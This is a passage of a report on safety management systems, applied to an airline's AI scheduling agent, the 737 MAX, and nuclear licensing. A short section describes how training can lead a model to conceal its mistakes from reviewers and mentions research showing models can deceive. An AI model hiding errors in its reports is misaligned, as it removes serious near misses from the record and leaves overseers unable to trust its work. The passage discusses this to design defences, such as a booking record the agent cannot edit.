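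Michigan Public (2025) reported that airliners and helicopters came close to each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 390 times a month. In 85 of these encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. None of the encounters ended in a collision, but by the 3/*n* formula, 15,214 encounters without a collision rule out only collision rates above about one in 5,000. At 390 encounters a month, a rate of one in 5,000 would mean a collision about every 13 months.

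Pilots did report the danger, filing about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters through one voluntary programme. Other reporting systems held more. Eighteen is far fewer than the roughly 4,700 encounters a year, but most of those probably didn't look dangerous from the cockpit. About 26 a year were very close.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, had software that automatically flagged risky encounters and produced 874 reports for the Washington area between June 2022 and May 2025. Homendy found that FAA reviewers had classified none of them as a near midair collision, because they were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule. The airline had an SMS but no access to the radar data on close encounters. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they had been setting off collision alarms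 in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

Controllers and helicopter operators had also formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the stretch of route beside the airport, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB's official account of the cause includes the FAA's failure to review the available data and to act on recommendations. So people had listed the hazard, but they could not change the route.

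Organisations often fail to learn from near misses that look harmless. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed US airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of serious danger. Madsen told The Daily Universe, a student newspaper, that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that "benign" ones might be overlooked (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016). A deferral that a planner approved and that delayed no flight would look about as benign as a near miss can.

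### How many kinds of failure are left

Reports can also give a rough idea of how much the airline has yet to discover. Suppose it has 200 reports about the agent, sorted by kind of failure, and 18 kinds have turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is

18/200 = 9%.

To see why, we can set aside one of the 200 reports at random. The chance that none of the other 199 describes the same kind of failure is 18/200, because 18 kinds were reported only once. If every order of arrival was equally likely, the 200th report is equivalent to a random pick, so it had about a 9% chance of describing a new kind of failure when it arrived. The chance for the 201st is almost the same.

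The algebra is short. If each report is of kind *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* reports is

Σ *n* *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by *n* leaves Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, the expected chance that a report is new when *n* − 1 others came before it. The next report has *n* before it, so the estimate is slightly high. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) credits the result to I. J. Good and Alan Turing. With 200 reports, the 9% could easily be out by five percentage points either way.

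In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the same count to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, they expect the model, before any further training, to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays.

The airline's estimate is most useful as a trend. If, after another 200 reports, the total is 400 and only eight kinds have occurred exactly once, the estimate falls to 2%. The airline has to keep the same categories throughout, because the estimate depends on how finely it sorts the reports. A clerk who files the moved deadline under "overdue inspection" removes a new kind from the count. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, saw this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. When they split 14 activity categories into 78 by the sensor's tilt and the intensity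 of movement, the share of the same data in thinly covered categories went up.

The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The next new kind of failure might be as minor as a misspelled work card or as serious as an explosion. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each category by its consequences. That is sensible for rare kinds that the airline has already seen, but nobody can weight a kind that nobody has thought of. The 9% also covers only reported failures. If planners never report that they approve deferrals without reading them, that failure could happen every night without affecting the estimate.

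Like the 3/*n* formula, the calculation assumes an unchanged system, and reports from before a model update contain no information about failures the update introduced. Suppose the 200 reports took a year to collect and the supplier updates the model every three months, so only about 50 reports concern each version. If 12 kinds of failure occur only once among those 50, the estimate for that version is 24%. The airline has to start again at the next update, though it can keep its reports about the database and the approval screen if those parts and the way the agent uses them have not changed.

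### Learning from an AI agent's near misses

Updates can undo earlier corrections as well as introduce new failures. If the airline corrected repeated deferrals by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions, the next version of the model might respond to that sentence differently. A correction in the blocking program would still work after the update.

Identical copies of a model can make learning faster. If a thousand airlines use the same agent and the supplier collects all their reports, each airline benefits from a thousand times as much experience, and one correction can reach all of them. But the copies may also fail together. Take a failure that ends in disaster one time in 1,000. A single airline would probably have hundreds of chances to notice it first. If an unusual date triggers it at all thousand airlines on the same night, and the outcomes are otherwise independent, the chance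 of at least one disaster that night is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A supplier could reduce this risk by giving a new version to ten airlines first, but if a date three months away triggers the failure, those ten will not encounter it any sooner than the others.

Many of an agent's errors are also hard for anyone to notice. The mechanic caught the moved deadline only because of an old printout, and the supplier, which might have records of what the model did, did not know the manufacturer's deadlines. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compare this kind of problem with tracking harm from pesticides, where knowledge is scattered among farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. The United States collects reports from all of them. By contrast, some AI developers have no channel for users to report harm, and existing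 forms don't always include a question about what happened. Independent databases of AI incidents often lack the details an engineer would need to prevent a repeat.

People hide mistakes when they fear punishment, so airlines protect those who report them. A model has no job to lose, but training can produce a similar result. If developers reward a model for work that its reviewers approve, work with a mistake they miss can get the same reward as work without one. Wei and Heim cite a demonstration that models can deceive. Concealment is especially damaging to an SMS because it may remove the most serious near misses from the record and leave the trivial ones. A promise not to punish the model would not obviously help. The airline needs a complete booking record that the agent cannot edit, and someone to compare it with the work that mechanics actually did.

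If a model helped someone to start a pandemic, learning from it afterwards would be too late. For harms this large, an SMS has to use earlier and smaller events, such as requests that a safeguard blocked, attempts that failed, or alarming behaviour in a test. These are near misses in a sense, and developers can create some of them deliberately. But if a failure never appears in a milder form, in testing or in use, an SMS has no evidence to learn from.

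### Whether safety management systems reduce accidents

There is less research on SMSs than their wide use suggests. Thomas (2012) searched seven databases and screened 2,009 articles for *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, a report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). Only 37 articles met his criteria, which included a numerical measure of a safety outcome. Three of these were about aviation and none about railways.

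| What the SMS was meant to prevent | Studies with objective measures, such as injury rates | Studies using only what staff reported about themselves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workplace injuries | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Rare catastrophic accidents | 4 | 10 | 14 |

Most of the 15 studies in the first cell found that an SMS, or some part of one, was associated with better safety. Two found significantly lower accident rates at companies with a certified SMS. But the studies differed on which parts mattered. One identified audits and accident investigation, another hazard tracking, and a third giving workers more say.

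The four studies of catastrophic accidents were less encouraging. In one, a standard audit of companies' safety management could not predict leaks of dangerous substances. Another found only weak evidence that a company's rate of everyday injuries predicts its major accidents, so a company with few falls and cut fingers may still be at risk of an explosion. A study of British offshore platforms did find fewer accidents where managers were more committed to safety.

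The quality of the evidence was low too. The only randomised trial among the 37 studies improved some aspects of factories' health and safety programmes but did not report whether fewer people got hurt. Many other studies asked managers to rate both their own SMS and their own safety record, and an optimistic manager is likely to rate both highly. Four studies with mixed results cannot support the claim that SMSs reduce catastrophic accidents. Thomas says in the body of his review that the research could not adequately answer the question, though he says in his summary that SMSs do "appear to reduce accidents and improve safety in high-risk industries".

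He also offers a common-sense defence. Nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, and a company doesn't need a trial to know that it should find out why an accident happened. This argument is fair for accident investigation but less convincing for a whole SMS, because some of its manuals, committees and training courses may do very little. Thomas worries that companies keep adding elements and never remove any, which leaves less time for the ones that work.

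Newer evidence on workplace injuries is better. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety at work. They matched these workplaces with similar ones and compared how injuries changed in each group, using data from 1995 to 2016. Certification reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%. Safer workplaces were also more likely to seek certification, and the matching was meant to correct for this. But it can't correct for factors such as a new manager who obtains the certificate and would have made the workplace safer anyway. Certification also doesn't guarantee improvement, since only one of three certified companies in Iran became measurably safer.

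A 20% reduction in injuries is worth having, but most workplace injuries come from known hazards. None of these results shows how often an SMS discovers an unlisted failure before that failure causes harm. The airline could measure this by recording, for each new entry in its hazard log, whether the first evidence was a harmless event or an injury.

Several recent Australian investigations found significant problems with how airlines used their safety management systems, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*. The study is under way and will document the common deficiencies.

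### Accidents that no organisation can foresee

In the early 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however well people manage them. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) describes the two properties he thought responsible. A system is complex when its parts interact in unfamiliar or unintended ways and specialists cannot see how their own part affects the others. It is tightly coupled when its steps have little slack between them and can happen in only one order, and substitutes are hard to find. Small failures in a complex system can combine in ways nobody has imagined. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone has worked out what is happening. Perrow called the result a *normal accident*, meaning that it comes from the nature of the system, not that it happens often.

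The airline has some of both properties. The scheduling agent and the flight-planning program interact in an unintended loop, in which each keeps an aircraft away from its inspection. A full hangar and departures at six in the morning make the operation tightly coupled. The agent may well tighten the coupling, because an efficient schedule leaves few of the empty nights that the airline needs when a job overruns.

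Wei and Heim draw on Perrow's theory to argue that severe incidents with general-purpose AI are inevitable over time. That may be true, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do. Any system with a constant risk of accident will eventually have one, and it matters a great deal whether that takes one year or a thousand. An SMS could greatly reduce the rate of accidents even if Perrow is right.

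Researchers on *high-reliability organisations* replied that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. In their account, these organisations make safety a strategic priority, pay close attention to how work is done, and treat small oddities as signs that something may be wrong.

Lo and colleagues offer some support for this view. They studied 211 American manufacturers with OHSAS 18001 certification and found that safety improved after certification, with larger gains at more complex and more tightly coupled companies. One would expect the opposite if management were powerless in such systems. But they had to use rough stand-ins, such as research spending for complexity and inventory levels for coupling, and they studied workplace safety, whereas Perrow was writing about catastrophes.

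A different objection is that the famous disasters were foreseeable. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people usually knew of the hazards beforehand, but organisational, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalization of deviance* for the way an organisation comes to accept something that should alarm it. Even Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident that prompted Perrow's theory, had a precursor at another plant.

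This argument is partly a product of hindsight. After an accident, investigators look for warnings of that particular accident, and in a large organisation they will usually find one. They seldom count the equally worrying warnings that came to nothing. Dobbe describes a similar bias in how investigators judge operators, whose choices often made sense given what they knew at the time. The Washington collision is less open to this objection than most, because the working group had specifically asked the FAA to move or remove the relevant stretch of route, rather than just voicing a general worry.

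The Washington collision also shows how practice can drift from the assumptions behind a procedure. Controllers there routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by eye, and this had worked so often that they came to expect a crew asking for this permission to have the right aircraft in sight. Homendy reports that long reliance on this method caused operating practices to drift in a way that made a collision more likely. The airline's night planner drifted in much the same way, as each unread approval that did no harm made the next one easier.

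Drift may reconcile the two theories. Lo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an organisation can stay highly reliable as long as it keeps paying attention, but that its attention tends to fade. If so, the airline has to compare practice with procedure at fixed intervals, even when nothing has gone wrong. The FAA's rules required a yearly review of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any for Washington. At the airline, a monthly check of how long the planner spends on each deferral would be enough to show that he approves forty in two minutes.

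The airline's best defence against the accidents Perrow had in mind is probably slack, such as a hangar space kept empty every night. This would cost money and usually achieve nothing, but an aircraft that missed its inspection for a reason nobody had thought of could use the space.

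## Aviation

Aviation divides responsibility for safety. Manufacturers show that a design is safe, airlines manage the hazards of flying it, and European air traffic services write a safety case when they change how they work. An airline would use its safety management system (SMS) to manage an AI agent that schedules engine mount inspections. The agent would not go through aircraft certification, because it runs on a server in an office, but the engine mounts were certified before the aircraft carried any passengers. This division is weakest when a design depends on an assumption about how people will operate it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed because of such an assumption.

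### Certifying a design

Rule 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations covers the systems and equipment on large aircraft, and Europe has a very similar rule. The worse a failure's consequences, the rarer the manufacturer has to show it to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's guidance on complying with the rule, sorts failures into five classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average rate |
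|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About one in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About one in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people other than the pilots seriously hurt or killed | About one in 10 million |
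| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About one in a billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

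1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = one in a billion.

The figure of one hundred was a guess. A catastrophic failure that nobody has listed gets no share of this budget, and nobody calculates its probability.

A second requirement is that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Engineers have to assume that any one component can fail on any flight. Failures that they cannot show to be independent count as one, so two sensors that the same ice could block would not satisfy the requirement. The FAA also treats the probabilities as an aid to engineering judgement, and does not normally accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is rare enough.

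An aircraft manufacturer looks for hazards with a functional hazard assessment. Its engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or malfunctioned, and assign each failure a severity class. The class determines how rare the failure has to be and how thoroughly they analyse its causes. If they set the class too low, they may never do the analysis that would have exposed the mistake.

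### Running the airline and changing the airspace

US airlines have had to run an SMS since the FAA introduced the requirement, known as Part 5, in 2015. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended it to charter and commuter operators, air tours, and companies that both design and build aircraft, engines or propellers. According to NAFA's *FAA Issues SMS Rules for Part 135 Operators*, the extension covers about 1,848 charter and commuter operators and 65 design or production companies. Existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to set up an SMS.

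The new rule also requires companies to tell one another about hazards. The FAA gives the example of a factory that assembles aircraft with a badly calibrated tool. Pilots at an airline notice small, repeated problems with the flight controls and report them. The airline tells the manufacturer, which traces the fault to the tool and sends repair instructions to everyone who has an affected aircraft. Under the older rules, the airline's SMS dealt mainly with hazards inside the airline.

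The evidence behind the extension is modest. Charter and commuter operators had 215 accidents between 2015 and 2019, and the FAA judged that an SMS could have mitigated 35 of them, but it made that judgement already knowing how each accident had happened. The FAA also estimated that the rule would cost $47.4 million a year. That estimate excludes the cost of fixing any hazards operators find through the new systems, because those hazards are not yet known.

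European air traffic service providers have to run an SMS too, and EU law requires them to make a safety argument for each change to their equipment, procedures or staffing. The provider sets safety criteria for the change, then argues that the service will meet them and continue to meet them. The regulator decides which of these arguments to review. A company that just supplies the provider with data, such as weather reports, need only show that its service will behave as specified.

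The best-known example predates the current law. In January 2002, European controllers halved the vertical distance between aircraft at cruising height, from 2,000 feet to 1,000. They could not test the change on a few aircraft first, because all aircraft in the same airspace have to follow the same rule. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, wrote a safety case beforehand. It set a limit of five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of vertical separation, and used ground stations to measure how accurately aircraft held their height. It later wrote another safety case using data from flights under the new rule.

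In the United States, the FAA's air traffic organisation has a safety management system and assesses the risks of changes, but it does not have to persuade a regulator outside the agency. This has become an issue with SMART, an AI system for predicting and managing traffic. In June 2026 the FAA planned to start using SMART in September, above 24,000 feet (Daleo, 2026, *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*). By October, Democrats on the House transportation committee wanted Congress's auditors to review how the FAA had assessed the risks (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). In late November they were still asking about safety testing, training and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). A published safety case would have answered at least some of these questions or shown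 that the FAA could not answer them.

### Why the division suits aircraft

A manufacturer can spend years analysing a design because it will sell thousands of nearly identical aircraft. Engineers take figures for their fault trees from the failure records of pumps, valves and sensors on earlier models. Every flight by any airline adds evidence about the whole fleet. If one airline finds a cracked part, the regulator can order all the others to check for the same crack.

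Weather, airports, rosters and maintenance vary between airlines and can change within a week. The manufacturer cannot analyse all these conditions in advance, but an airline's staff can watch for problems. Airspace has no fleet of identical copies to learn from, because each region has its own routes and traffic, so it makes sense to argue the safety of each change separately.

The scheduling agent fits this division badly. Its supplier may replace the model before anyone has much experience with it, and each airline connects the agent to different software. But aircraft can also change during development, and manufacturers can misjudge how pilots will use them.

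### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres close to a stall, these engines made the nose rise more easily than the certification rules allow. Boeing corrected this with ordinary software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

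In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed. It needed both a steep angle and a high g-force to activate, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing's engineers rated a false activation in normal flight as "major". That rating allowed a false activation about once in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. It also exempted MCAS from the ban on single failures, so the system could rely on one sensor.

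The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the aircraft pitching down and start to correct it within about four seconds. If it kept happening, they would follow an existing drill and cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested the hazard by moving the stabiliser in a simulator and watching pilots respond. The engineers did not simulate a sensor failure, which on the real aircraft also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and sets off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots then have to work out which of several apparent emergencies is real.

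Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. In 2020, investigators for the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic.

In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit on stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it, so a faulty sensor could keep pushing the nose down. Boeing kept the hazard rating at "major". The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most crews had never heard of it.

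On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew a MAX from Bali to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the captain cut the power to the motor, and the crew landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's maintenance report mentioned the speed and altitude warnings but not the shaking column or the switches they had used to regain control. The aircraft took off again the next morning with the same sensor and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

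The FAA responded on 7 November by ordering airlines to add instructions to the flight manual, based on the existing drill. In December its analysts estimated that, without a change to the software, MCAS would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. If each aircraft flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 288 million hours, and a catastrophic failure at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would cause about 0.3 crashes. The estimated risk was therefore about fifty times the limit.

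The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The crew cut the power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, as the instructions required, but they were flying too fast to move it by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days.

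Boeing's failure was partly a failure to identify hazards. Its engineers listed false activation of MCAS from the start, but they did not identify how that hazard would change if the same sensor also set off other warnings. They then kept the old hazard rating for a more powerful version of MCAS. By December 2018 the FAA understood the risk fairly well, but it relied on a reminder to pilots, which is among the weakest kinds of control.

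### What the expert panel found

Boeing was still developing an SMS when the MAX crashed, and afterwards extended it to the whole company. Congress ordered an independent review, which the FAA published in 2024 as the *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Under an ODA, a manufacturer's own employees can approve parts of the work on the FAA's behalf. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews.

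Boeing's safety management system (SMS) followed the international framework on paper, but the company had concentrated on risk management and had not fully implemented the other components. Many employees did not know what the SMS was for. Boeing counted how many people had finished the training but did not measure what they had learned. It revised its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023 and described the changes only as "Major Rewrite".

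Boeing employees did not trust the anonymity of the official reporting channel and usually told their managers about problems instead. The panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved these concerns systematically. A manager who set an employee's pay might also investigate that employee's report. Boeing had reorganised its delegated staff, who numbered more than 1,000, to protect them from pressure, but the panel still saw opportunities for retaliation through pay and furlough rankings.

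Although the panel's task was not to investigate the crashes, two of its findings bear closely on MCAS because they show that the people best placed to question the four-second assumption had lost influence. Boeing's expertise in human factors, the study of how people use equipment, had declined through reorganisations and downsizing since it developed the 757 and 767. Pilots' views also did not consistently reach the highest decision-makers.

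The panel relied mainly on interviews, so it could not measure how often the system failed to catch a hazard. Its work ended in February 2024, and Boeing may have improved since. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing alone.

### What would have caught it

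A safety case for MCAS would have needed a claim that one faulty sensor could not cause the loss of the aircraft. The claim's context would have included the original speed range and the 0.6-degree limit. Raising the limit to 2.5 degrees would have made that context false and forced a review of the argument. The four-second response would have been an assumption, and the ten-second result a defeater that needed an answer.

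The evidence would have had to come from a realistic simulator test in which ordinary airline pilots, with no warning about MCAS, faced a failed sensor and every alarm it causes. I expect this test would have been more useful than any diagram. Without it, a safety case could have relied on the "major" rating, shown that the sensor fails less than once in 100,000 hours, and looked sound even though the aircraft was dangerous.

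A safety management system would have needed a way to get the test pilot's result to somebody who could change the rating, and it would have needed to include pilots in a review of the 2016 change. Reports from airlines could hardly have prevented the first crash, because the warning flight landed only the night before, but they could have prevented the second. By December 2018 the FAA and Boeing knew of a crash and a near miss with the same cause, and had an estimate of 15 more crashes, but they had no level of risk, agreed in advance, at which somebody had to ground the fleet.

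Changing the design was more dependable than either. In the version that returned to service in the United States in late 2020, MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the control column. Congress also told the FAA to require manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the FAA included this in its 2024 guidance.

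### Machine learning in aircraft

Testing alone cannot support a one-in-a-billion claim, so aviation regulators rely on the way engineers develop software. The more severe the consequences of a failure, the more rigorously engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and show that the code does nothing else. They cannot do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted in training, and no requirement corresponds to any one of them.

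The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done the most to find a replacement. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

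For a learned system, EASA wants evidence about the training data as well as the finished model. The developer has to define the conditions in which the system will work, show that the data represent them, and test how the model handles inputs it has not seen. Somebody then has to monitor the system in service for declining performance and changes in the data. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The same question would have been worth asking about Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

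EASA proposed its first detailed rules for AI in November 2025. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that they cover Levels 1 and 2, and supervised and unsupervised learning. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June EASA also published draft guidance on Level 3 and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

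The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It separates "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A frozen model suits aviation's existing methods much better, because engineers can test the same version that will fly and assess each update as a design change. The agency plans to start with lower-risk uses and gain experience before moving to more critical ones.

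Both regulators need an industry standard that defines what evidence is sufficient. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have worked on one together since 2019. In August 2025 they expected to publish it in June 2026, according to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting material, including example uses and an analysis of reinforcement learning, is due in mid-2027.

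As of early December 2026, manufacturers have neither final European rules nor a finished standard for certifying machine learning in aircraft. EASA's September paper lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved system. The cockpit products closest to use are advisory. One finalist in an EASA competition that September helps crews compare options in emergencies and other difficult decisions, and its developer stresses that the pilot still decides.

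Aviation can adopt AI sooner on the ground, where aircraft certification does not apply. EASA would let an organisation use some AI tools without qualifying them, provided a person or another system independently checks all of their output. The airline's blocking program might meet that condition for overdue inspections, but not for the rest of the agent's schedule.

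## Nuclear power

A company that runs a nuclear plant has to argue that the plant is safe and manage its hazards from day to day. A British nuclear licence requires both. The industry's accidents show how the argument and the management can each fail, and its engineers have thought longer than most about safety systems that fail together.

### The British licence

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor in Britain without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). Condition 23 requires "an adequate safety case" for any operation that may affect safety. Other conditions, listed in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), cover training, incidents, emergency arrangements and management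 systems.

Operating rules connect the safety case to daily work. If a safety case assumes that a tank always holds at least 500 tonnes of cooling water, condition 23 requires the company to turn that assumption into a limit that control room staff must keep to. The airline's safety case assumed that the scheduling agent could not change inspection deadlines, but no operating rule turned that assumption into a limit.

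The company needs a valid safety case at every stage of the plant's life, from early design to decommissioning. ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide that inspectors have used since June 2026, says that before a risk exists, the case should show how the company will control the hazard. For example, before construction starts, it should show that the layout does not rule out safe operation. At least every ten years, the company also reviews the whole plant against modern standards, including its actual condition and its management. This review makes it harder to assume that an old plant is safe because it has run for thirty years, as people assumed of the Nimrod.

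ONR's inspectors do not check every page. They sample the case, concentrating on the largest hazards and the least certain claims, and they may not insist on any particular notation. They compare what they find with a set of principles, which ONR is now revising. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), includes these levels for accidents:

| Yearly risk | Unacceptable above | Inspectors stop seeking improvements below |
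|---|---|---|
| One person's death from radiation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| An accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Inspectors use the levels to decide where to look. The levels have no legal force, and the company still has a legal duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable.

ONR is also trying to make safety cases shorter. A government review called for a "fundamental reset", and ONR replaced two guides with one so that companies would write practical documents for their own staff, according to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). ONR's draft principles would also change when inspectors stop seeking improvements. For faults that the plant must withstand, they would stop once the dose to the public was below 0.1 millisieverts, instead of 0.01, according to ONR's consultation paper (2026).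 Both doses are small compared with the roughly two millisieverts that a person in Britain gets each year from natural sources. ONR plans to publish the final principles by the end of 2026.

### The American report and the international standard

An American applicant traditionally submits a preliminary safety analysis report to get a construction permit and a final one to get an operating licence. Each report describes the plant and site and analyses a standard set of accidents. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review it chapter by chapter against published criteria.

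The report's contents overlap heavily with those of a British safety case, but the American applicant has to show that the plant meets the regulations, whereas a British company must also consider whether it could reasonably do more. Like other prescriptive regulation, the American approach depends more than the British one on the regulator having thought of the right accidents. American operators update the report regularly, but the NRC has not required the full review that British operators carry out every ten years.

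In its 2016 standard on leadership and management for safety, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls for each organisation to have a single management system that covers safety, security, quality, cost and everything else, so that managers consider a budget and its effect on safety together. Senior managers remain responsible for the system, and the organisation must arrange independent assessments of its leadership and safety culture. IAEA standards generally bind a plant only if its government adopts them.

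### Five layers and three kinds of analysis

Defence in depth means providing several barriers, as independent of one another as possible, so that a later one can stop what an earlier one misses. ONR's draft principles follow the IAEA in dividing it into five levels:

| Level | Purpose | Example at a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Strong materials and generous margins |
| 2 | Catch abnormal operation early | Alarms and automatic controls |
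| 3 | Control the faults that designers planned for | Automatic shutdown and emergency cooling |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident | Extra pumps and generators brought in from elsewhere |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a release | Evacuation |

Engineers use design-basis analysis mainly to test level 3. They list the faults the plant has to withstand, which under the draft include any internal fault more likely than about one in 100,000 a year. The list also includes natural hazards severe enough to occur only once in 10,000 to 100,000 years. For each fault, the engineers assume that the worst single failure happens in the safety equipment, that other equipment is out of service for maintenance, and that the plant starts in the least favourable condition its rules allow. Operators should not have to do anything vital for about 30 minutes. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX, by contrast, relied on pilots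 responding within about four seconds.

The engineers then calculate the radiation dose and check for a *cliff edge*, where a slightly worse event would have far worse consequences. ONR forbids them from avoiding the requirements by splitting one fault into several rarer ones, a method that would work on an airline's risk matrix.

Probabilistic risk assessment, which the British call probabilistic safety analysis, covers many more combinations of failures and uses realistic estimates instead of pessimistic ones. The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails, using fault trees to estimate the probability that a system fails. Adding up the likelihoods of all the sequences that damage the reactor core gives the yearly chance of core damage. Later stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and whom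 it would harm. The results help engineers find weak points. If one type of accident contributes about a tenth or more of the total risk, ONR expects the company to understand and justify it.

For the most hazardous plants, ONR also requires severe accident analysis, because the other two analyses may be "incorrect or incomplete", an event may be worse than anyone assumed, or a safety measure may fail in an unpredicted way. This is how nuclear regulation deals with unlisted failure modes. Many different accidents lead to a few similar conditions, such as melting fuel or a build-up of hydrogen, so engineers can prepare for those conditions without knowing what will cause them.

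### When two systems fail together

Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 100 years. It has two emergency cooling systems, each of which fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of losing the outside supply and both cooling systems is

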